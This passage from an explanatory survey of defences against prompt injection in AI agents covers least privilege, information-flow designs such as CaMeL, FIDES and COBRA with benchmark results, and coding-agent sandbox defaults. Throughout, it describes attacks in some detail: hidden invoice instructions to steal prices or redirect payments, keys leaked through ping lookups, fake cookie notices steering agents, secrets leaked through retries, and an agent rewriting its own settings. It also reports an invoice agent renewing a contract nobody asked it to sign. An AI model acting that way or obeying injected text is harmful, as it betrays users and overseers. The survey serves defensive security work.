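Limiting an agent to trusted recipients may not stop data from leaking either. In May 2026, Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. These emails could contain images hosted on outside servers. When the user opened one, the mail program requested the images and sent data to the attacker in the request. The data could include links that let anyone download the user's files.

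Despite such cases, Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove without making the agent much less useful. That is often true of an agent that answers questions, but less so of one whose job is to send things. In 2025, Meta expected that some popular uses would not fit its rule, such as a background process where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta's Muse, launched the following year, is an agent of that kind.

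### An assistant that pays supplier invoices

A company's accounts department shows what each restriction costs. Suppose its assistant handles supplier invoices with these permissions:

- **It reads** emails and attached invoices from suppliers, and from anyone posing as one.
- **It can see** purchase orders, contract prices and supplier records, which include bank details.
- **It can** send email, edit the supplier records, and pay invoices into the account on record.

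An attacker might hide instructions in an invoice. The assistant could be instructed to email the prices that rival suppliers charge, or to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's so that payment for the next genuine invoice goes to the attacker. A cruder attacker might give no instructions and just bill for goods that nobody ordered.

The table removes one element at a time and leaves everything else as it was.

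| Element removed | Attack that ends | Attack that remains | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text from outside; suppliers instead enter an order number, date and amount in a form | Hidden instructions of either kind | A bill with a false amount | Reading invoices that arrive by email, which staff must now retype |
| Sight of orders, prices and supplier records | Theft of rivals' prices | A bill for goods nobody ordered, which is now harder to catch | Checking each invoice against its order |
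| Sending email | Theft of prices by email | Changed bank details | Asking a supplier for a missing order number |
| Editing supplier records | Changed bank details | Theft of prices by email | Updating the records when a supplier changes banks |
| Paying | Any payment without a person | Theft of prices, and changed bank details that mislead whoever pays | Paying routine invoices unattended |

Removing private data satisfies Willison's rule but not Meta's, because the payment system is also sensitive. Removing the data also makes one kind of fraud easier, since the assistant can no longer check whether a bill matches an order. An operator who worried only about leaks could therefore choose the design that loses the most money.

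The company can limit each of these elements without removing any of them entirely. Ordinary software could read the order number from each invoice, look up the supplier, and start a fresh session in which the assistant sees only that supplier's orders and prices. The supplier already knows most of this information, so it would have little to steal. This follows the privilege-dropping rule for information but not for payments, because no supplier may pay itself. The payment system would therefore check each payment against the order, and a clerk would make all changes to bank details.

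The assistant could still answer questions and pay routine bills without help. It could not notice that one supplier charges twice as much as another for the same part, because that requires seeing both suppliers' prices. It would still pay for goods the company ordered but never received, unless someone gave it delivery records to check.

### Means of limiting access

**Read-only access** lets an agent look things up without altering them. It would stop an attacker from changing the bank details but not from stealing the prices. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could only search and answer, but data still got out. OpenAI warns that an update can add write access to a connection that was read-only when a company approved it, so someone has to review the change before the agent can use it.

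**Separate identity.** An agent often works through its user's account, which is convenient but gives it access to everything the user can reach. OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording the person it acts for. The company can then grant the invoice assistant fewer permissions than the clerk who uses it, and can shut it off without locking the clerk out. If a payment goes missing, the company can also check the log to see whether the clerk or the assistant made it.

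**Short-lived credentials** are passwords or digital tokens that expire soon after use. In OpenAI's scheme, each task begins with a token that records who asked for the work and what it covers. The agent's harness exchanges this token for narrower ones, each valid for one system and one kind of action. The invoice assistant would get one token to read one supplier's orders and another to request a payment. OpenAI advises keeping longer-lived passwords and keys outside the context window, so the model cannot reveal them to a stranger.

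Expiry mainly protects against a thief who copies a token and tries it later. It does much less against an injection, because the misled agent uses the token while it is still valid. OpenAI points out that ending a task can leave its tokens working in other systems, and that cancelling a token does not stop work already under way, so a security team needs to be able to end tasks and cancel tokens.

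**Limits on amounts** cap the loss even when nobody notices the attack. If the payment system refuses any payment over £2,000 from the invoice assistant, an attacker could still have it make twenty payments of £1,900, so the system also needs a limit on the total, such as £10,000 a day. An attack can then cost about £10,000 before someone can stop it if a clerk reviews the payments every morning, or £200,000 if the clerk reviews them after twenty working days. The payment system has to enforce these limits itself, because an attacker's text could cause the model to exceed a limit that is only written in its instructions.

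Willison similarly advises that any cloud computing keys a coding agent can see should belong to an account that runs nothing important and has a strict spending limit.

Even a small payment can commit a company to a large obligation. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and decides to renew it to keep invoices moving. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Conventional payment software would stop because its rules do not cover renewals, and an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask. OpenAI proposes tying the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments, even when every system involved would accept the payment.

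### Policies written for each task

Limiting an agent's authority to its task requires a policy for each task, and people will not write one for every request. In several research systems, a language model therefore reads the request and writes the rules in a formal language. An ordinary program then enforces them. For the GitLab comment, the rules would allow the agent to open issue 7745 and post one comment there, and nothing else.

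The rules can be wrong even when enforcement is completely reliable. Users notice rules that are too narrow because the agent fails at its task, but rules that are too broad appear to work until an attacker uses the extra permission. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusing access by default on related grounds. A mistake in a system that grants access explicitly tends to cause a refusal, which people detect quickly, whereas a mistake in a system that lists only what to forbid may go unnoticed. Refusing by default makes a forgotten permission harmless, but it does not help when the model writes down a permission the task never needed.

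*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that existing systems typically rely on a language model to translate the user's request into a formal policy, and that nobody has validated the model's output. Ideally, the request and the policy would permit the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. A user may say not to share sensitive data, for example, but a formal policy must specify which files are sensitive and what counts as sharing. The paper treats even limiting the difference between the request and the policy as an open problem, and it does not report how often generated policies are wrong.

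A policy that is too broad causes a security failure only if the agent also misbehaves. Suppose the policy is too broad in 5% of tasks, and a hostile message misleads the agent in 1%. If the two errors were independent, both would happen in one task in 2,000. But if the model that writes the policy has read the same message, the attacker can try to cause both errors at once. Generating the policy from the user's request alone, before the agent opens anything, is therefore much safer. This is harder for the user's second request, because by then the agent has already read a stranger's text.

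A policy also has to refer to something the program enforcing it can recognise. A browser agent clicks and types, and a click is only a position on the screen, so a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, which identify the action. It relies on the website's operators to explain what those messages mean.

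### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also examines eleven attacks on real products and marks which of five security principles each one broke. Besides least privilege and complete mediation, which requires every request to go through a check, the principles are:

- Secure information flow keeps sensitive data from reaching places that should not have them.
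- Tamper resistance protects the trusted parts of the system, including the policy, from alteration.
- Allowing for the human weak link means designing for people who approve things by mistake or set them up wrongly.

| Attack | What the attacker achieved | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot hid private data in a link that the user clicked | Information flow, least privilege, complete mediation |
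| Devin, exposed ports | The coding agent put its whole file system on the internet | Information flow, least privilege |
| Devin, secret leaks | The agent sent out stored passwords and keys | Information flow, least privilege |
| Cursor | The code editor leaked project secrets and cloud credentials | Information flow, least privilege |
| Claude Code | The agent leaked keys through a command for testing connections | Information flow, least privilege |
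| AI ClickFix | An agent pasted a hidden command into a terminal and ran it | Information flow, least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT memory | The app sent the user's later conversations to the attacker | Information flow, tamper resistance |
| Amp | The coding agent rewrote its own settings to allow more commands | Information flow, tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Code in the user's browser stole the token for their account | Information flow, complete mediation |
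| Terminal DiLLMa | Control codes in the model's output took over the user's terminal | Information flow, complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |

All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, six violated least privilege, three violated complete mediation, two violated tamper resistance, and two violated the principle about human weakness.

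The paper counts the first Devin case as a failure of information flow because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown origin. Every indirect prompt injection breaks the principle by that standard, which makes it less striking that all eleven cases do. The six cases that break least privilege are more informative, because an injection can succeed without the agent having excessive permissions.

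The paper's case descriptions do not quite match its table of broken principles. The descriptions add least privilege for the ChatGPT memory attack, because the app could contact any server, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for the Cursor attack. They omit human weakness for the Operator attack. Counting from the descriptions gives seven attacks for least privilege, four for complete mediation, three for tamper resistance and one for human weakness.

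The sample was not random either. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Rehberger's blog, which is also one of the paper's listed affiliations. They are what one very capable researcher looked for and found, so a company cannot use the counts to judge which failures are most common.

The individual cases are better evidence than the totals. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran ping automatically. Ping tests whether another computer is reachable, and it first looks up the computer's name to find it. The attacker injected instructions to put secret keys into that name, so the lookup sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled. Anthropic had limited the agent's permissions, but the attack got around the limit through one exception that looked harmless.

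In the Operator case, the user asked the agent to investigate a GitHub issue. The attack worked because the agent could also open a settings page on another site where the user was logged in. The table does not classify this as a failure of least privilege, though it arguably should, because the task did not require the second site. A policy like the one for GitLab issue 7745 would have blocked the agent from opening that site, even with the model completely fooled.

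## Keeping untrusted content away from the agent's decisions

Tight permissions limit what a misled agent can do, but a stranger's text can still influence how the agent uses the permissions it has. Some designers therefore assume that any model reading such text will sometimes be fooled, and they leave the choice of actions to a model that never reads it.

### Two models instead of one

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program. One model, the planner, takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads text from outside. The other, the reader, processes outside text and has no tools. The program, which he called the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

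Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller does so, but shows the planner only the name VAR1.
3. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the reader and stores the reader's answer as VAR2.
4. The planner asks the controller to display VAR2, and the summary appears on the user's screen.

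If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the reader may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything, and the planner never receives the instruction. Willison allowed the planner to receive the reader's answer only when the controller can check it against a fixed set of categories. For example, the planner may receive the label "urgent", because an attacker cannot fit an instruction into that word.

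Willison called his solution "pretty bad". The design is harder to build than an ordinary assistant, and one mistake that lets outside text reach the planner undoes the protection. A hostile email could also make the model that reads it write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a stranger's website.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, pointed out another problem that he had missed. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner can choose the steps without seeing the notes, but it needs the reader to extract the address. Anyone who can alter the notes can therefore decide where the document goes, even though the assistant still fetches one document and sends one email, as the user asked. An attacker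 could change the amount of a payment in the same way.

### CaMeL, step by step

The DeepMind paper introduced a system called CaMeL, which keeps the planner and the reader and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted the criticism of his design and explained how the new one works. For the request about Bob, it goes roughly as follows:

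1. **The planner writes a program.** It works from the user's words alone and uses a restricted version of the Python programming language. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. **An interpreter runs the program.** The interpreter is ordinary software. Nothing in the notes can add a step, because the program is already written.
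3. **The reader extracts the values.** The program can require an answer in the form of an email address, so a paragraph of instructions would not fit.
4. **The interpreter tags each value.** The tags record the value's source and who may read it, and they carry over to anything the program computes from that value. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities.
5. **A policy checks the send.** Policies are short Python functions that the interpreter evaluates whenever the program calls a tool, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. In Willison's example, the policy allows an email to a recipient the user already trusts, and otherwise asks the user.

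Now suppose an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with their own. The planner writes the same program, because it has not seen the notes. The reader returns the attacker's address, which has the right form, and the interpreter tags it as coming from the notes. Under the policy, this address is not a trusted recipient, so the interpreter stops and asks the user. With only the two models, the document would have gone to the attacker.

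CaMeL does not determine which address is Bob's. If Bob's real address were also new, the user would get the same question about it and would need to know the answer. A policy based on who may read the document works better when the company's drive already lists Bob as a reader, because only his address passes. That policy would also help if the attacker changed the document's name to that of the payroll file, which Bob presumably may not read.

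### Labels and how they combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a method computer scientists developed in the 1970s. It attaches labels to data, updates them as a program uses the data, and checks them before the data goes anywhere important. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a Microsoft system called FIDES.

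Each piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted party could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data takes the most restrictive label of each kind. For example, a summary of a trusted, public document and an untrusted, secret one is untrusted and secret.

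A more detailed version lists people. Suppose Ana is the user, and that she, Bob and Carol can all edit the meeting notes.

| Data | Who could have written it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Ana, Bob, Carol | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| Requested document | Ana | Ana, Bob |
| Summary of both | Ana, Bob, Carol | Ana, Bob |

Anyone who could have written to either source could have influenced the summary, so its possible writers are the union of the two sources' lists of writers. Only people who may read both sources may read the summary, so its permitted readers are the intersection of the two lists of readers.

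FIDES uses the labels in two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its details come from trusted data. The second allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it, so the agent could not send the summary to Carol. The second policy does not stop an injection by itself. A fooled agent could still send Bob the summary when nobody wanted it to, although Bob is allowed to read it.

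Applied strictly, these policies would block a lot of ordinary work. A sales assistant could not quote a customer one price from a secret price list, and an agent could not act on a to-do list that arrived by email. Information-flow control therefore allows two exceptions. Declassification releases specified secret information, such as that one price. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, for instance after the user has read the to-do list and approved it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, deciding when it is safe to grant these exceptions is a longstanding challenge.

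### Why one context window spoils the labels

An interpreter can follow each value through an ordinary program. But a language model takes in everything in its context window at once, and nobody can yet reliably tell which parts influenced a given sentence of its output. It is therefore safest to assume that the output carries the labels of everything in the window.

Under that assumption, the second FIDES policy would stop the mail assistant from the first section from replying to anyone, even with a one-line acknowledgement that drew only on the message it was answering. The assistant has read twelve overnight messages from, say, twelve different people. Each message may be read only by the user and its sender, so the user is the only person allowed to read all twelve. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this problem label explosion. Once every piece of data has every label, the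 labels can't be used to tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

FIDES avoids the problem by giving the planner only a variable name, as in Willison's design, when a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can read everything else directly. It can open a variable if it needs to, but its later actions are then more tightly restricted.

Researchers have suggested finer methods for labelling a model's output, such as removing one source from the context and measuring how much the model's choice of action changes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research problem.

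### Narrow answers and rebuilt files

FIDES also labels the reader's answers by how much information they can carry. The planner can require a yes or no, or one item from a list, and software prevents the reader from producing anything else. A policy may let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but not on a paragraph from the same email.

Like rebuilding a suspect file in a safe format, this discards whatever does not fit the permitted form. Neither method stops false content that does fit. If the question is whether to pay an invoice, one false "yes" is enough to get it paid.

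A policy that limits the size of each answer a program takes from an untrusted document should also limit the number of answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so a program that takes enough small answers from a document can let the document's author choose almost anything.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (June 2025) describe six designs of this kind in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

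| Pattern | What it forbids | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any other action, and any influence from the results | The agent cannot use what it finds |
| Plan then execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Extra or different tool calls | Outside text can still change what a tool call sends, and the plan cannot adapt |
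| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One document influencing how the agent reads another | A document can still get itself misclassified, and no model can compare the full texts |
| Dual LLM: Willison's planner and reader | The planner reading outside text | Outside text can still supply a false address or amount |
| Code then execute: the model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Outside text changing the program | Outside text can still change the content the program handles |
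| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | The prompt influencing the final answer | The answer cannot use details from the deleted prompt |

The last pattern protects against the user instead of a third party. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's words, and only then lets the model write a reply from the search results.

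The patterns share the principle that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Some of the patterns achieve this only in part. For example, if the user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, a hostile calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can rewrite the message, which could cause harm if the boss acts on it.

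### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office settings, with injections planted in the data they read. CaMeL's designers wrote in 2025 that their approach "effectively solves" the benchmark, but they also found that agents completed fewer tasks with the added security. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the information-flow designs of 2025 reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 30%.

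In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI. The table gives the results for the two models they used with both systems.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
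| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

There were only 16 banking tasks, each run three times, so the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more either way. The drop with CaMeL's policies on is still hard to dismiss because it was large for both models.

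These figures may understate the value of the policies, which stopped only a handful of attacks and almost halved the number of completed tasks. Two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack needed a tool call that no sensible plan for the task would contain, so fixing the plan in advance defeats those attacks without any policy. For example, an attack that orders the agent to send money fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions.

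The policies matter more when an attacker supplies false data instead of instructions. Choi and colleagues' forged data attacks succeeded against CaMeL 23.1% of the time with its normal policies. None succeeded in CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks data that influences a value indirectly by determining which part of the program runs. Choi and colleagues caution that complete policies are much harder to define in real use than in a benchmark.

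RANDORI completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies because its planner can write endorsements into the program before any real data arrives. It also tests the program in a simulated world and corrects mistakes there, so real outside data never influences the corrections. When Garby and colleagues removed the endorsements, task completion with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%.

### Leaks in the tracking

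A policy that checks labels works only if the labels are correct. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to go unlabeled in CaMeL. In one, a program marks a bank customer as rich, then removes the mark if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that removes the mark never runs, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. The program can then email an attacker if the mark is still there, which reveals that the customer is rich.

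The other leak occurs because CaMeL retries when a program fails. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each failure can reveal one bit of it. The retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so an attacker could repeat the process until they had the whole secret.

RANDORI's interpreter closes such gaps. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted data in their system cannot influence anything labelled trusted unless the program explicitly endorses it. The one exception is that the data may still affect whether the program finishes. FIDES leaves a larger gap, since an observer who can see which tools it calls, and in what order, may learn something about the secrets it has read. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because they decided that preventing it would rule out too much useful work.

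Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an attacker hides an instruction in a company database. The agent that queries the database and the agent that coordinates the work both treat the text as untrusted. But the text then reaches a third agent, which handles email and whose planner reads it directly. That agent sends private information to the attacker, even though every agent in the system uses CaMeL.

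### Fewer interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that counting completed tasks understates the value of these designs. Many commercial agents ask for approval before every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action fails a policy check. They built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES and gave its planner the policies so it could look for ways to do the task without breaking them.

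PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving actions one at a time. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can then do all ten. Without that endorsement, the user would have to approve each action separately.

PRUDENTIA, using o3-mini, completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks with no human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, about half as many as FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks.

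These figures come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would reject any harmful action the agent asked about. An endorsement covers more actions than an approval does, so a user who endorses a hostile email by mistake allows the attacker ten actions instead of one.

PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. It blocked every attack and never needed approval. Attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded between 14.6% and 61.1% of the time, depending on the model and the site. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to read what strangers had written.

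### Agents that use a screen

Fixing a plan in advance is much harder for an agent that works with a mouse and keyboard, because it doesn't know what will be on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner handles this by writing out many possibilities beforehand. At each step, the reader describes the screen, a second check compares the description with what the planner expected, and the interpreter follows the matching branch of the plan. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and almost as many branches, compared with about 5 tool calls in plans for AgentDojo.

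The CaMeL-NOVA system retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded, but only 28% on the first attempt. The quality of the planner mattered most, so newer models may do considerably better.

An attacker cannot add a branch to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a plan might include a step for closing cookie notices, since so many websites have them. The researchers drew a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both.

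*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) presented a stronger design called COBRA. Its planner also lists which sites, operations and values each branch may use. COBRA enforces these limits with a modified ceLLMate, which checks the browser's messages instead of the agent's clicks.

The team that built the COBRA defence tested 74 attacks on three agents. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an unprotected agent, 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA and never against COBRA. COBRA still completed 97% of the harmless versions in the wider benchmark. CaMeL-NOVA fixes the agent's plan but omits the policies that the original CaMeL would apply to the values inside it, so its result shows how little a fixed plan alone protects those values. The COBRA team also built the benchmark, so COBRA's perfect score is less impressive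 than it would be against attackers trying to beat it.

On 361 general computer tasks, COBRA with Claude Sonnet 5 completed 38.8%, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent using the same model. In that test, COBRA checked only which sites the browser contacted. To check what the agent does within a site, it needs a description of the site's operations. On WASP, all 14 attacks that misused a site the agent was allowed to visit succeeded without such descriptions, and none succeeded with them. Few sites publish descriptions for agents. A program that Zingrillo and colleagues wrote to generate them covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks. Of 11 of those tasks that COBRA had already completed, it still completed 10 under the stricter checks.

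### Instructions found on the way

All these designs work best when the steps of a task don't depend on what the outside data contains. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent. An example is forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague. Completing whatever is due today in a to-do app and following a README to install software are not data independent, because nobody can plan the steps without reading the list or the README.

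One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With its policies off, CaMeL wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction named. The planner never saw the file, but the program still gave the file's author control of the tools, and two attacks succeeded as a result. RANDORI failed only twice, in a similar way, when the user asked it to pay a bill by following a text file that the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked the attack but also could not pay a genuine bill this way.

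### False facts

Labels record where data came from, not whether it is true. Even a digital signature on a document proves only who signed it. If a company's policy is to trust bank details sent by a supplier, a thief using the supplier's email account will pass every check.

A system can refuse to rely on any fact it cannot trace to a trusted source, but this soon makes it inconvenient to use. Zingrillo and colleagues gave COBRA 11 tasks that each lacked a necessary detail, such as the delivery address for an order. COBRA completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the detail, but none when the user told it to use the record on file, because it could not verify that the record was genuine.

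The check does not always receive the facts it needs. If an online shop's checkout message contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement could display a false price, so it cannot enforce a spending limit on that site. These designs also do not stop bad advice, such as the apartment recommendation.

### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write its policies and keep them up to date. This worries Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades and says he still struggles with the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service, so he doubts that ordinary users will manage. If the policies are too cautious, the agent will ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

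COBRA's planner writes the rules. To measure how often it gets them right, Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct rules for 30 cases by hand and compared them with COBRA's. COBRA's were right in 28 cases. In one of the remaining two, they blocked something the user had authorised, and in the other they allowed something the user had not. One dangerous error in 30 is encouraging for such a difficult job, but with so few cases the true rate of dangerous errors could be as high as 17%.

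## Sandboxes and control of outgoing traffic

Checking tool calls one by one gets harder when an agent can write and run its own programs, as coding agents do. Permission to run shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer, can let an agent delete files, read passwords and contact any server. Operators therefore put such agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach. This is like opening a found USB stick on a disconnected computer that holds nothing valuable, where a malicious file can do little harm.

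### What the agent shares with its host

Sandboxes differ in how much the agent shares with the host, the computer that runs it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, matters most because it controls access to files, memory and the network. An agent that exploits a flaw in a kernel it shares with the host may be able to take over the host.

| Type of isolation | What the agent has to itself | What it shares with the host |
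|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Very little; the operating system refuses certain requests | The kernel, and usually most files, at least for reading |
| Container | A file system and a set of running programs | The kernel, and any folder the operator connects |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The physical hardware, the software that divides it up, and any connected folder |
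| Separate computer | Everything, including the hardware | Only the network, if there is one, and whatever people copy across |

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a virtual machine when a company's security policy requires a separate kernel. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the guide for its command-line coding agent, describes gVisor, an option between a container and a virtual machine. gVisor handles a container's requests in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Google calls it the strongest isolation that Gemini CLI offers.

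A stronger sandbox does not protect secrets that the agent inside it can read. The EchoLeak attacker did not need to escape a sandbox, because Copilot could already read the company's files and send data out. Anthropic warns that an agent in any sandbox with a network connection can still leak whatever it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project folder can still change the code there. If a developer later runs that code outside the sandbox, it runs with the developer's permissions. Malware can leave a disconnected computer in a similar way, inside a copied document. Docker, which makes container software, advertises virtual machines for agents with "no path back to the host". That claim is too strong for any sandbox that shares a project folder with the host.

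People can also weaken a sandbox for convenience. Docker starts and manages containers through a control channel, and Anthropic points out that a process with access to this channel in effect has access to the host. A container connected to the channel is therefore not much of a barrier. Yet Google says this connection is required to turn on Gemini CLI's sandbox when Gemini CLI itself runs inside a container.

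### Which protections are on by default

Infections through AutoRun fell sharply only after Microsoft changed the default for everyone, so a coding agent's default settings matter. The table shows the defaults in documentation from June to November 2026. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent | Isolation by default | Network by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's computer | None; the user has to turn the sandbox on | No sandbox limits |
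| Claude Code in the cloud | A virtual machine run by Anthropic | A list of allowed sites |
| Codex on the user's computer | A restricted process that can write only in the project folder and temporary folders | Off |
| Codex in the cloud | A container run by OpenAI | Off once the agent starts work |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own cloud environment | A list of allowed sites, mainly sources of software |
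| Gemini CLI on the user's computer | The sandbox for the whole program is off | Open, even in the default macOS sandbox |

Codex on the user's computer has the most cautious defaults of the three local agents. OpenAI acknowledges that it can still read files almost anywhere on the computer, and so can commands in Claude Code's sandbox. These include files that hold passwords. Reading them is less dangerous when commands have no network connection, but anything the agent reads still goes to the company that runs the model.

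A sandbox may not cover the whole agent. The one in Claude Code applies to shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. GitHub's firewall blocks connections to sites that are not on its list, but it doesn't cover MCP servers either, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

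If a component of Claude Code's sandbox is missing, the program runs commands without the sandbox by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may also retry it outside, usually after the user or an automatic check approves. This behaviour conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default, which an organisation can follow by changing two settings.

### Every route out

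If a sandbox has a network connection, its security depends on complete mediation, which means that the reference monitor checks every request that crosses the boundary.

An agent can send data out in many ways, such as by opening a web page, loading an image, downloading a software package or passing data to an add-on. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes a route that is easy to overlook. Chat services such as Slack and Discord automatically fetch any link that someone posts so they can show a preview. If an attacker tricks a chatbot into posting a link with private data in its address, the chat service sends that data to the attacker's server when it fetches the link, even though the chatbot has only posted a message.

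Removing every route out of the sandbox and adding back a single one with a check on it is safer than trying to block each route, because designers are likely to miss one. On Linux, Anthropic runs sandboxed commands in an environment with no direct network connection. The commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays requests and checks each destination against an initially empty list of allowed sites.

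The attack on Claude Code that leaked secrets through ping, a command that needed no approval, shows what can happen without this arrangement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts it as a failure of least privilege and secure information flow but not of complete mediation. That is defensible, since Claude Code had a rule that allowed ping, but nothing checked where the data was going.

Anthropic has fixed the flaw. When the current sandbox is on, ping cannot send anything out, so the protection no longer depends on someone recognising that a familiar command could carry data.

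### Lists of allowed sites

A list of allowed destinations works fairly well for coding agents, which mostly use a predictable set of sites. OpenAI has one for its staff's use of Codex. The agent can reach expected destinations, cannot reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

A sandboxed program can still leak data through an approved site if strangers can receive data there. Anthropic gives GitHub as an example, because allowing the whole site also allows the parts an attacker controls. Anthropic's proxy also relies on the site name that a program supplies, and by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic. A program may therefore be able to reach another site by supplying an approved name.

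A proxy can also keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a setup in which the agent has only a limited credential for GitHub. The proxy checks the agent's request, for instance that it uploads code only to the agreed branch of the project, and then attaches the real credential. A misled agent can still misuse any access the proxy allows.

### Safe Url

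A general browsing assistant cannot be limited to a short list of sites, so OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether the exact address is already public rather than whether the site is reputable.

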